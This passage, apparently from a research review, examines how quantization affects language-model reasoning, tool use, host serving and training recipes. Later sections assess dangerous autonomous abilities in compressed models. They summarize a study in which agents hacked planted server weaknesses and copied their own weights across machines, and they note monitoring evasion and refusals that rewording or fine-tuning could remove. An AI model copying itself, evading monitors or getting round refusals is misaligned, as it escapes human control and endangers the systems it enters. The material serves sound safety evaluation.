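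Speed affected the results at least as much as errors did. On the hard tasks, the median run of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 took 46 minutes in 16 bits and 26 in 4 bits. The newer Qwen 3.8 succeeded in 8 of 12 hard attempts in 8 bits and 4 in 16 bits, partly because the slower 16-bit version ran into the time limit seven times. But on the easy tasks, the 8-bit version had four fewer successes. In one easy task, the 16-bit version put a time limit on 20 of its program runs. The 8-bit version never did, and two of its three attempts hung until the system stopped them. The researchers suspect that quantization weakens such precautions before it weakens reasoning about the problem, but the evidence comes from only a few attempts, and agents at other precisions got stuck in the same way.

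The τ²-bench error rates give a rough estimate of how many calls an agent could make in a longer task before reaching the limit of ten failures. It would reach the limit after about 51 calls on average if 19.5% of calls fail, and after about 26 if 38.3% fail. Gemma-4-31B made only seven to nine calls per telecom episode, so it usually finished long before either point. A longer task with the same limit would expose the difference between the two error rates. Qwen-3.6-27B, with an error rate of 0.5%, would make about 200 calls before its first failure of this kind. These estimates assume a constant error rate, but Gemma's rate fell in its longest conversations.

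## Models released in low precision and the versions that hosts serve

In most of the tests so far, researchers compressed a finished model themselves. Many people instead use a 4-bit version that the developer prepared, or a hosted copy whose precision they don't know. Developers can train a model to tolerate low precision, which helps a great deal at 2 and 3 bits but less reliably at 4. Comparisons of hosts have found large differences in behaviour, but they seldom show whether low precision was the cause.

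### How quantization-aware training works

During quantization-aware training, the program keeps two versions of every weight, a latent one in high precision and a rounded one in the finished model's format. At each step, it rounds the latent weights, runs the model on the rounded ones and measures the loss. It then calculates the gradient to find which way each weight should move, and moves the latent weight slightly in that direction.

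Suppose the step size is 0.10 and a latent weight is 0.34, so the model runs with 0.30. If each update adds 0.004 to the latent weight, the model still runs with 0.30 after two updates. The third brings the latent weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.40. Without the latent copy, the weight would round back to 0.30 after every update.

Rounding has no useful gradient, since a weight of 0.34 still rounds to 0.30 after a tiny change, so the program calculates the gradient at 0.30 and applies it to 0.34. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch leaves the quantized model with a higher loss than full-precision training would reach. Their method readjusts the scale and offset of each group of weights at every step, giving priority to the weights that affect the loss most.

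The training target also matters. Developers can train the quantized model to predict text or, as Google did with Gemma 3, to match the original model's probabilities. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Training on text brought the loss back to the original's 0.408, but the quantized model's probabilities differed noticeably from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.311. Matching probabilities gave a slightly higher loss, 0.416, but a KL divergence of only 0.004.

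### Developers' own figures

NVIDIA's recent graphics processors can calculate directly in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. According to *QATFactory* (2026), each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, and the activations also use 4 bits. The table shows the scores that Xin and colleagues reported for three NVIDIA models on the 2025 AIME exam.

| Model | 16 bits | NVFP4, no training | NVFP4, trained on text | NVFP4, trained to match the original |
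|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron, 7B | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason had learned maths and programming through reinforcement learning. The training text came from an earlier stage of its development, so using it undid some of what the model had learned since and left it 12.6 points worse than with no training. Training each of the three models to match its original's probabilities recovered between two thirds and all of its AIME loss. These results are somewhat inflated, because Xin and colleagues tested ten saved versions from each training run and reported the one with the best average on the same benchmarks.

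The first two models lost abilities in different orders. Without further training, the 49-billion-parameter model lost 30% of its AIME score and 7% of its GPQA-Diamond score, while the 9-billion-parameter model lost 2% and 8%. Models labeled NVFP4 also use different mixtures of number formats. In the smaller model, NVIDIA kept the attention layers and the first and last two layers in BF16.

NVIDIA tested long inputs on one release, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the original scored 35.9. The low-precision version scored 31.3 without further training and 34.3 after training to match the original. The trained version kept 96% of the original's score on AA-LCR, compared with 99% on AIME.

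The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters released in November 2025. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the company did this because reasoning models write such long outputs that quantization often lowers their scores substantially. Moonshot AI trained the mixture-of-experts parts with 4-bit weights and published every score at that precision. It also reports that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, far more than in any of the agent tests above.

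Those scores describe the model that people run, but nobody can calculate retention without a higher-precision score to compare them with. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the model at 594 GB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter, and the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct at 1 TB, or about 8 bits. The successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so most of its weights are probably in 4 bits as well.

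### How much of the loss training removes

Counathe and colleagues trained versions of the reasoning Qwen3-4B at three precisions to match the original model. The table compares the results with GPTQ, which involves no training.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | RULER (long-document retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 98.2 | 77.9 | 87.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 97.8 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| QUASAR, 4-bit | 97.5 | 73.8 | 88.0 |
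| GPTQ, 3-bit | 95.8 | 49.4 | 73.3 |
| QUASAR, 3-bit | 95.2 | 60.5 | 84.4 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| QUASAR, 2-bit | 77.4 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

Training did not improve scores at 4 bits. At 3 bits it recovered 11 points on both AIME and RULER. At 2 bits it made an otherwise useless model usable, but the model kept only 79% of its MATH-500 score, 68% of its RULER score and 18% of its AIME score. As in the post-training tests, the model lost the most on hard multi-step problems.

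The tests also covered Google's quantization-aware release of Gemma 4 E4B. MRCR requires the model to find one particular earlier reply in a long conversation, and LongProc requires long, structured outputs.

| Test | 16 bits | Plain 4-bit rounding | Google's release | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.9 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| LongProc | 56.7 | 35.1 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| MRCR, 64,000 tokens or more | 15.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
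| RULER | 89.7 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Average of ten scores | 38.1 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 35.8 |

Google's version recovered about a third of the average loss. It recovered most of the loss in long outputs but none on the longest MRCR conversations, where it kept 52% of the original's score. The average counts MRCR three times, and Counathe and colleagues are promoting a competing method. In the file format that llama.cpp uses, Google's version averaged 35.6, compared with 35.2 for a good version quantized after training, so llama.cpp users would gain little from Google's training.

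A low-precision model can also read long inputs well but fail to finish its own answers. After the same researchers converted Qwen3.5-9B to NVFP4 with GPTQ, it scored 91.3 on RULER, slightly above the original's 90.1, but its AIME score fell from 74.5 to 29.9. On MATH-500, 41% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit unfinished, compared with 14% for the original. Training with ordinary rounding cut this to 16% and raised the AIME score to 65.3. The GPTQ version had a lower KL divergence than the trained version (0.029 against 0.033), so a check of next-token probabilities on existing text would have favoured the version that left more answers unfinished.

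Neither NVIDIA's comparisons nor Counathe and colleagues' include closed-book questions about rare facts. The closest test is SuperGPQA, which has multiple-choice questions on specialized graduate subjects. Google's Gemma release scored 39.7 on it, against 42.1 for the original. Training may restore abilities that its text doesn't cover. When Xin and colleagues trained AceReason to match its original on programming text alone, it scored 62.0 on the maths test AIME, the same as after training on maths and programming together. But maths and programming share skills in a way that unrelated facts do not, so this result is weak evidence that training would restore rare facts missing from its text.

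### The same model at different hosts

A host can change a model without telling its users. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) checked 31 endpoints, each a Llama model at a particular host. They collected ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages from every endpoint and from Meta's published weights, and counted how often two continuations had the same character in the same position. If the host runs the same model, a continuation from the host should match one from the published weights about as often as two from the same source match. For the smaller models, they repeated the test with programming problems and general instructions.

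"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, when less than one would be expected by chance: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do.

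The test's flags don't match what the hosts disclosed. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, was the only host to disclose quantization, and all its endpoints passed. Perplexity's outputs varied less than the reference's. For example, three sample continuations of one passage all named the same publisher and year. A lower sampling temperature would explain that more naturally than rounding. A pass is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged, because in trials with known changes, such as quantization and watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77% under easier conditions than the audit's.

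Tests can flag an endpoint for adding as little as one token to a prompt. In *AgentProv* (2026), token counts suggested that five of nine endpoints were adding hidden text to users' messages, and Gao and colleagues' test rejected all five. A test based on which tools the model chose accepted four of them, including three that had added only about one token. Those hosts may well have been running the right weights. *DiFR* (2025) compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with reference runs at known precisions and found large differences, but warns that a different tokenizer or prompt template can produce the same pattern as heavy quantization. *Token Arena* (2026), which scores endpoints on similar grounds, labels its lowest band "quantized or modified".

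Moonshot runs a public check on hosts of its Kimi models. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check replays a fixed set of requests and compares the host's decisions to call a tool, and the calls themselves, with those of Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between hosts are widespread and that wrong sampling settings caused many of the anomalies users reported. Moonshot added the 2025 AIME exam to its checks because long answers reveal quantization damage and cache errors that short tests miss.

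vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one repair and gives the best evidence about causes. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, while the same model running on vLLM, a widely used serving program, produced 218. Much of the gap came from the prompt template. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of calling a tool. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000, with no change in numerical precision.

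Over 300 invalid calls remained, some of them to tools that the request hadn't offered. Gemma-4-31B made the same kind of mistake more often after quantization, but here nobody had changed the precision, so a template error can also cause a poor score. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls with a filter, which can produce a perfect score and would hide any increase that quantization caused.

Hosts may also fine-tune the model, add safety layers or route requests to a related version (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). To isolate the effect of precision, a tester has to run the model at two precisions with the same software, template and settings, as Jang and colleagues did. The trivia scores in an earlier section are also uncertain, because Li collected answers through hosted services and assumed that how a model is served doesn't affect its factual recall. If Migdał's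 results for one model hold for others, that assumption is roughly right for hosts using 5 bits or more, but not for a host using 3.

### An agent that searches for a better recipe

Developers tune the quantization method for each model because the choice matters so much. In *QDA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that on Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ scored 5.1 points higher than GPTQ with 4-bit weights but 12.3 points lower with 3-bit weights. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, do this tuning with a library of 21 quantization methods that it could combine.

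A full test of one candidate takes 23 to 86 GPU-hours, so the agent first ranked candidates by their KL divergence from the original model on held-out reasoning text, which takes minutes. In 82% of 44 pairs of quantized models, the model with the lower divergence was also more accurate. The agent then had a few promising candidates write full answers to hard problems.

That second check caught a failure that the first had missed. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B, the agent had calibrated GPTQ on the original model's answers, which cut the divergence by 30%. But 12 of 191 long answers hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck in a debugging loop. The difference is a little over two standard errors, but the agent acted on it. It generated 600 hard prompts and adjusted the scales by training on 1,200 of the quantized model's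 own long answers. Its final version scored 1.3 points above the best published recipe.

Across four models, the agent's recipes beat the best published one by an average of 0.9 points with 4-bit weights, 1.4 when the activations were also quantized to 8 bits, and 2.2 with 3-bit weights. Much of the gain came from the library and the fast scoring. On Qwen3.6-35B, two conventional search programs with the same library and scoring came within 0.1 points of the agent with 4-bit weights, but fell up to 1.2 points behind in the lower-precision formats.

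The researchers also ran one search on GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model in the 2026 reasoning tests. Its developer released it in FP8, so FP8 is the reference here. NVIDIA and Red Hat had each published an NVFP4 version.

| Test | FP8 | NVIDIA | Red Hat | Agent's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 84.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 83.3 |
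| GPQA-Diamond | 86.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.3 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 68.7 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 67.9 |

Maths degraded most in both published versions. The agent recovered most of that loss but little of the loss in science. The losses are small for a model with 4-bit weights and activations, which fits the pattern that larger models tolerate quantization better.

A search for a quantization recipe preserves the abilities its score measures, sometimes at the expense of others. On Qwen3.5-9B with 3-bit weights, the agent's recipe scored 70.7 on maths, up from 67.5 with the best published recipe, but 59.3 on instruction following, down from 63.7. Li and colleagues tested maths, science, programming and instruction following, but not rare facts, long documents, tool use or languages other than English. To preserve one of those, a user would have to add it to the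 score, and someone could preserve a dangerous ability in the same way.

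## Tests of dangerous autonomous abilities in models that run on modest hardware

Dangerous autonomous abilities let a model pursue harmful ends over many steps with little human direction, for example by breaking into computers or copying itself to new ones. A model doing this on modest hardware would usually be compressed. Almost nobody has tested the same model on such tasks before and after compression. Most arguments about whether compression makes models safer therefore combine evidence about which abilities the dangerous tasks require with evidence about how well compressed models retain those abilities on ordinary tests.

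### What dangerous autonomous use requires

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the risk of losing control of an AI system into three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. Capability covers autonomy (sustained action towards a goal without human help), hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They measure 13 aspects of these factors with 29 tasks, then multiply the three factor scores to get an overall risk score. If compression cut a model's capability score from 0.8 to 0.6 and left the other two unchanged, its overall score would fall by a quarter.

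Across 13 models with at least 14 billion parameters, the total correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant that the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model didn't detect it. Capability alone didn't explain the results, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores but Gemini failed more often. The comparisons cover model size, design and reasoning mode, but not precision. The framework fits human misuse poorly, because a person supplies the motive.

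Self-replication needs a narrower set of abilities, which RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, divides into obtaining resources such as computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on other machines and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reviews this work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task, but the benchmark did not test the steps together in one run.

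Companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies even as models got better at it. Anthropic's policy first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, made it a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. The thresholds that remain are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Nobody could use such vague thresholds to work out how much ability a compressed model must lose before it counts as safe.

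Hacking tests also require agents to recover from mistakes. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents solved easy and moderate hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They typically succeeded on the first try or not at all.

The table sets these requirements against the compression results from the earlier sections.

| Requirement | With 4-bit weights | With harsher compression |
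|---|---|---|
| Planning and hard reasoning | Usually a few points lost on hard maths, more in small models | About 14 points lost on AIME at 3 bits in one 8-billion-parameter model, total collapse at 2 bits without retraining |
| Tool use | Final scores mostly hold, but one model's wrong calls doubled | Collapse between 3 and 2 bits in three small agents, large losses in some distilled students |
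| Keeping track of long histories | Small losses at moderate lengths, clear losses at 128,000 tokens | Less than half of retrieval ability left at 128,000 tokens with a 2-bit KV cache |
| Finding and using software weaknesses | No detectable loss in one small test | No test |
| Obtaining computing power and setting up software on it | No test | No test |
| Specialist knowledge | 12 to 27% of simple facts lost in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Obscure facts decline quickly at 3 and 2 bits |

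The two requirements most directly related to the danger have the least evidence. The table lists requirements for misuse, so it omits refusals, which hinder misuse. Compression sometimes weakens refusals, but anyone who has the weights can also remove them by fine-tuning.

### The hacking and self-replication study

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published what they believe is the first demonstration of a model breaking into a computer and copying itself there in a single run. Pan and colleagues had earlier seen a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copy itself in 70% of runs, but they had given it access to the destination. In the Palisade test, the agent received one prompt and then, without human intervention, had to find a weakness in a web application, take full control of the server, and get a working copy of the model running on it.

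The four open-weight models were from Alibaba's Qwen family. They ran on one or two data-centre graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each, which cost $1 to $8 an hour to rent. The Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Graphics cards | Runs without a refusal | Took full control | Working copy |
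|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Two H100s | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | One A100 | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | One A100 | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | One A100 | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 36 of 82 | 94% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% |

The smallest Qwen model's lead over the largest is uncertain. The smallest succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and the largest in 9 of 47, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, and the two models used different agent software. If refusals count as failures, the smallest model succeeded 27% of the time and the largest 7%, but the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get around them.

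Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to work. GPT-5, from August 2025, took control in 96% of its runs but never got a copy working. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen took control in 28 runs, transferred the weights in 27 and had a working copy in 16. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to agents that ran out of context or transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is doubtful for the context failures, since autonomous operation requires managing a long history.

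The copies could continue the attack. Starting from a successful copy, the 122-billion-parameter model copied itself again in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% of runs against a third. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the US, then Finland, then India, each with a different weakness, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each step succeeds a third of the time, all three succeed about 4% of the time, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, not that it is likely.

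The test environment was much easier than a real network. Each server had one planted, easy-to-exploit weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and it stored login details that real web applications rarely expose. The prompt gave the agent the server's address. Every server had graphics cards that could run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They told the agents to replicate, so the results show whether the agents can replicate, not whether they would try to without being told.

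Outside experts made similar points. O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that the weaknesses were planted and said he knew of no real-world case of malware spreading this way with local language models. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about AI acting on its own.

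### The precision of the models in the study

Air and colleagues don't state what precision they used, but their largest model almost certainly ran in 8 bits. At 16 bits, its 122 billion parameters would take up 244 GB, and two 80 GB cards hold only 160 GB. The weights that the agents copied came to about 119 GB, or 7.8 bits per parameter. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, also suggests using FP8 to halve the number of cards. The study therefore shows that an 8-bit model can hack a simple target and copy itself. It doesn't show whether compression lowered the success rate, because it had no 16-bit run for comparison. Most earlier tests found little loss at 8 bits.

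The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB in 16 bits, so it could have run uncompressed on its 80 GB card. Air and colleagues describe it as within reach of consumer hardware because it has fewer than 40 billion parameters, a limit the research group Epoch AI set for cards like NVIDIA's RTX 5090. That card has 32 GB of memory, so an 8-bit version would leave about 5 GB for the KV cache. That is little for an agent with a long history, and a user would probably choose 4 bits instead. The claim about consumer hardware thus depends on a 4-bit version, which the study doesn't report testing.

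Quantizing the larger model to 4 bits seems to lower its scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-NVFP4*, the page for a 4-bit version, lists scores falling from 92.9% to 91.7% on AIME and from 87.5% to 86.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on four other tests changed by less than half a point. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights would need roughly 69 GB and fit on one of the study's cards. None of the six tests involves tools or long histories.

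### Results from public institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test the hacking abilities of open-weight models. None of the 2026 results described here compares a model's performance on hacking tasks before and after compression, and most are for models far too large to run on modest hardware.

CAISI came closest to such a test in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the Chinese model in FP8 because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version. To check that quantization had done no significant harm, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME exam. This was a weak check of hacking ability, because neither test involves tools and GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a maths exam similar to AIME, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed there. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model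 gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another large open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* separates short tests of particular skills from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these simulations, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the record of steps doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. Testers would have the same difficulty explaining why a compressed model stalled.

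The strongest of these open-weight results is from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights are probably mostly 4-bit. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a joint AISI and CAISI assessment put Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Low precision evidently doesn't rule out substantial hacking ability, but the model would need about 20 of the 80 GB cards used in the replication study.

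Closed models are well ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, these two models broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI had switched off their safeguards for the test.

Few studies of small models isolate the effect of compression. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tested Gemma 4 E2B and E4B on hacking puzzles in 4-bit versions that need less than 6 GB of memory. All the models it tested were quantized, so there are no 16-bit scores for comparison.

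García-Carrasco and colleagues' test with known software bugs is the only direct comparison of 16-bit and quantized models. Across the three models tested in both versions, agents succeeded in 59% of 90 attempts at 16 bits and 60% of 150 attempts at 8 or 4 bits. With so few attempts, a true loss of 10 percentage points is still plausible.

The same data give firmer evidence that a compressed larger model uses limited memory better than an uncompressed smaller one, as in the reasoning tests. In 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 took up 14 GB and succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts. The 9-billion-parameter version in 16 bits took up 18 GB and succeeded in 12. On the four hardest tasks, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters failed all 24 attempts, while every 27-billion-parameter version succeeded at least once. Compression can therefore increase what modest hardware can do, even if it weakens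 the model somewhat.

### Whether compression removes the abilities that matter

Compression might be a partial safeguard because small losses compound over long autonomous tasks. The 122-billion-parameter model had to pass nine recorded milestones to produce a working copy. If compression lowered its chance of passing each one by 5%, its success rate would fall from 19% to about 12%. Such tasks also depend on reliable tool calls, long histories and hard reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks can hide losses in these areas, for example by allowing many errors.

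There are several arguments on the other side:

- **Agents can try again.** Of the 175 runs in García-Carrasco and colleagues' test that failed with their first submission, 55 succeeded later. The recovery rate was between 20% and 40% for every version, quantized or not. Repeating a whole task also narrows the gap. At a 19% success rate, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time, and at 12% they do so 72% of the time.
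- **Missing facts can often be looked up,** for example in a software package's documentation.
- **Larger models lose little at 4 bits,** at least on the benchmarks that people have run.
- **Users choose what to protect.** Someone who wants a particular ability can calibrate or retrain the model on text that exercises it.
- **A smaller file leaves more room.** On an 80 GB card, a 27-billion-parameter model leaves at most 26 GB for the KV cache in 16 bits and about 66 GB in 4 bits. If memory is what limits an agent's history, quantization makes a longer one possible.

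Looking things up, however, requires access to a source, and García-Carrasco and colleagues' agents had no internet access. It also lengthens the history, and a compressed model may handle long histories less well. Air and colleagues kept histories short by handing the copying to a second agent, but more of the 122-billion-parameter model's runs failed at the handover than at any other stage. The model took full control in 30 runs, and the second agent located the model's files in only 12 of them.

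Retries become much less useful after the first few. In the bug test, each attempt from the third submission on succeeded about 3% of the time, so an agent would need about 23 more attempts for an even chance of success if the attempts were independent. They are not independent when a model repeats its errors, as when one 8-bit agent submitted 243 inputs that all contained the same formatting mistake. On the four hardest tasks, 94% of the tokens went to runs that failed.

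Against a defended network, failed attempts may also raise an alarm. The replication study's servers had no defences, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or penalties for triggering alerts when it tested GLM-5.2. Errors therefore hindered the models less in both tests than they would in reality, though how much less depends on the defenders. Copying a model produces large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics cards, but both are normal in companies that work with AI. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, while each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Extra errors would help defenders only if they responded much faster than the 10-day median.

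Calibration is also limited, since it helped much less at 4 bits than after pruning. Protecting long autonomous operation would require a test that measures that ability, and García-Carrasco and colleagues' ten tasks alone took about 100 hours of computing.

On balance, the evidence gives little reason to expect 8-bit or good 4-bit versions of models with at least 27 billion parameters to be much less dangerous than the originals. The argument that compression removes abilities essential to causing harm is far stronger for very small models, heavily pruned models and models quantized to 2 bits without retraining. At 3 bits, the outcome probably depends on the quantization method.

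### Hacking compared with weapons knowledge

Losing rare facts should matter less for software attacks than for weapons. In the bug test, the agents had the program's source code. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the agent identified the right function and the right flaw early on. Success depended on whether the agent could build an input that was correct in every detail, and whether it checked its own work when the software rejected the input. A model can forget many obscure facts and still do this, but one that makes careless errors or gets stuck in loops can't do it reliably.

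Software also gives an agent quick feedback, such as a crash, that it can use to adjust. A model that only has a computer gets no comparable feedback on biological or chemical work. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models on finding errors in biological laboratory procedures and on hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. It could not rule out that most models had crossed its early-warning line for these risks. For self-replication, most models were still below the line, apart from some reasoning models. These tests date from mid-2025, before the Palisade study, and they too covered models of very different sizes without isolating the effect of compression.

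Heavy compression probably reduces the danger more in the weapons case. The necessary details are specialised, so low-precision models are likely to lose them early and small distilled models may never learn them. Errors are also harder to catch, because a user without expertise would struggle to tell which steps of a fluent explanation, like the distilled medical model's, are wrong. Documents can supply some of the missing knowledge, but only if the user has the right ones and the model reads them correctly. Compression to 4 bits reduces the danger less in a large model, which starts with more knowledge and keeps most of it.

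CAISI's benchmark of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are accurate. If compression weakened a model's refusals, as it did for some models in UniComp, the compressed version could look more dangerous than the original on that benchmark even though its answers were less accurate. A useful experiment would run one model at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits with its refusals removed, and score its biology answers for accuracy and its hacking runs under a tight limit on errors.
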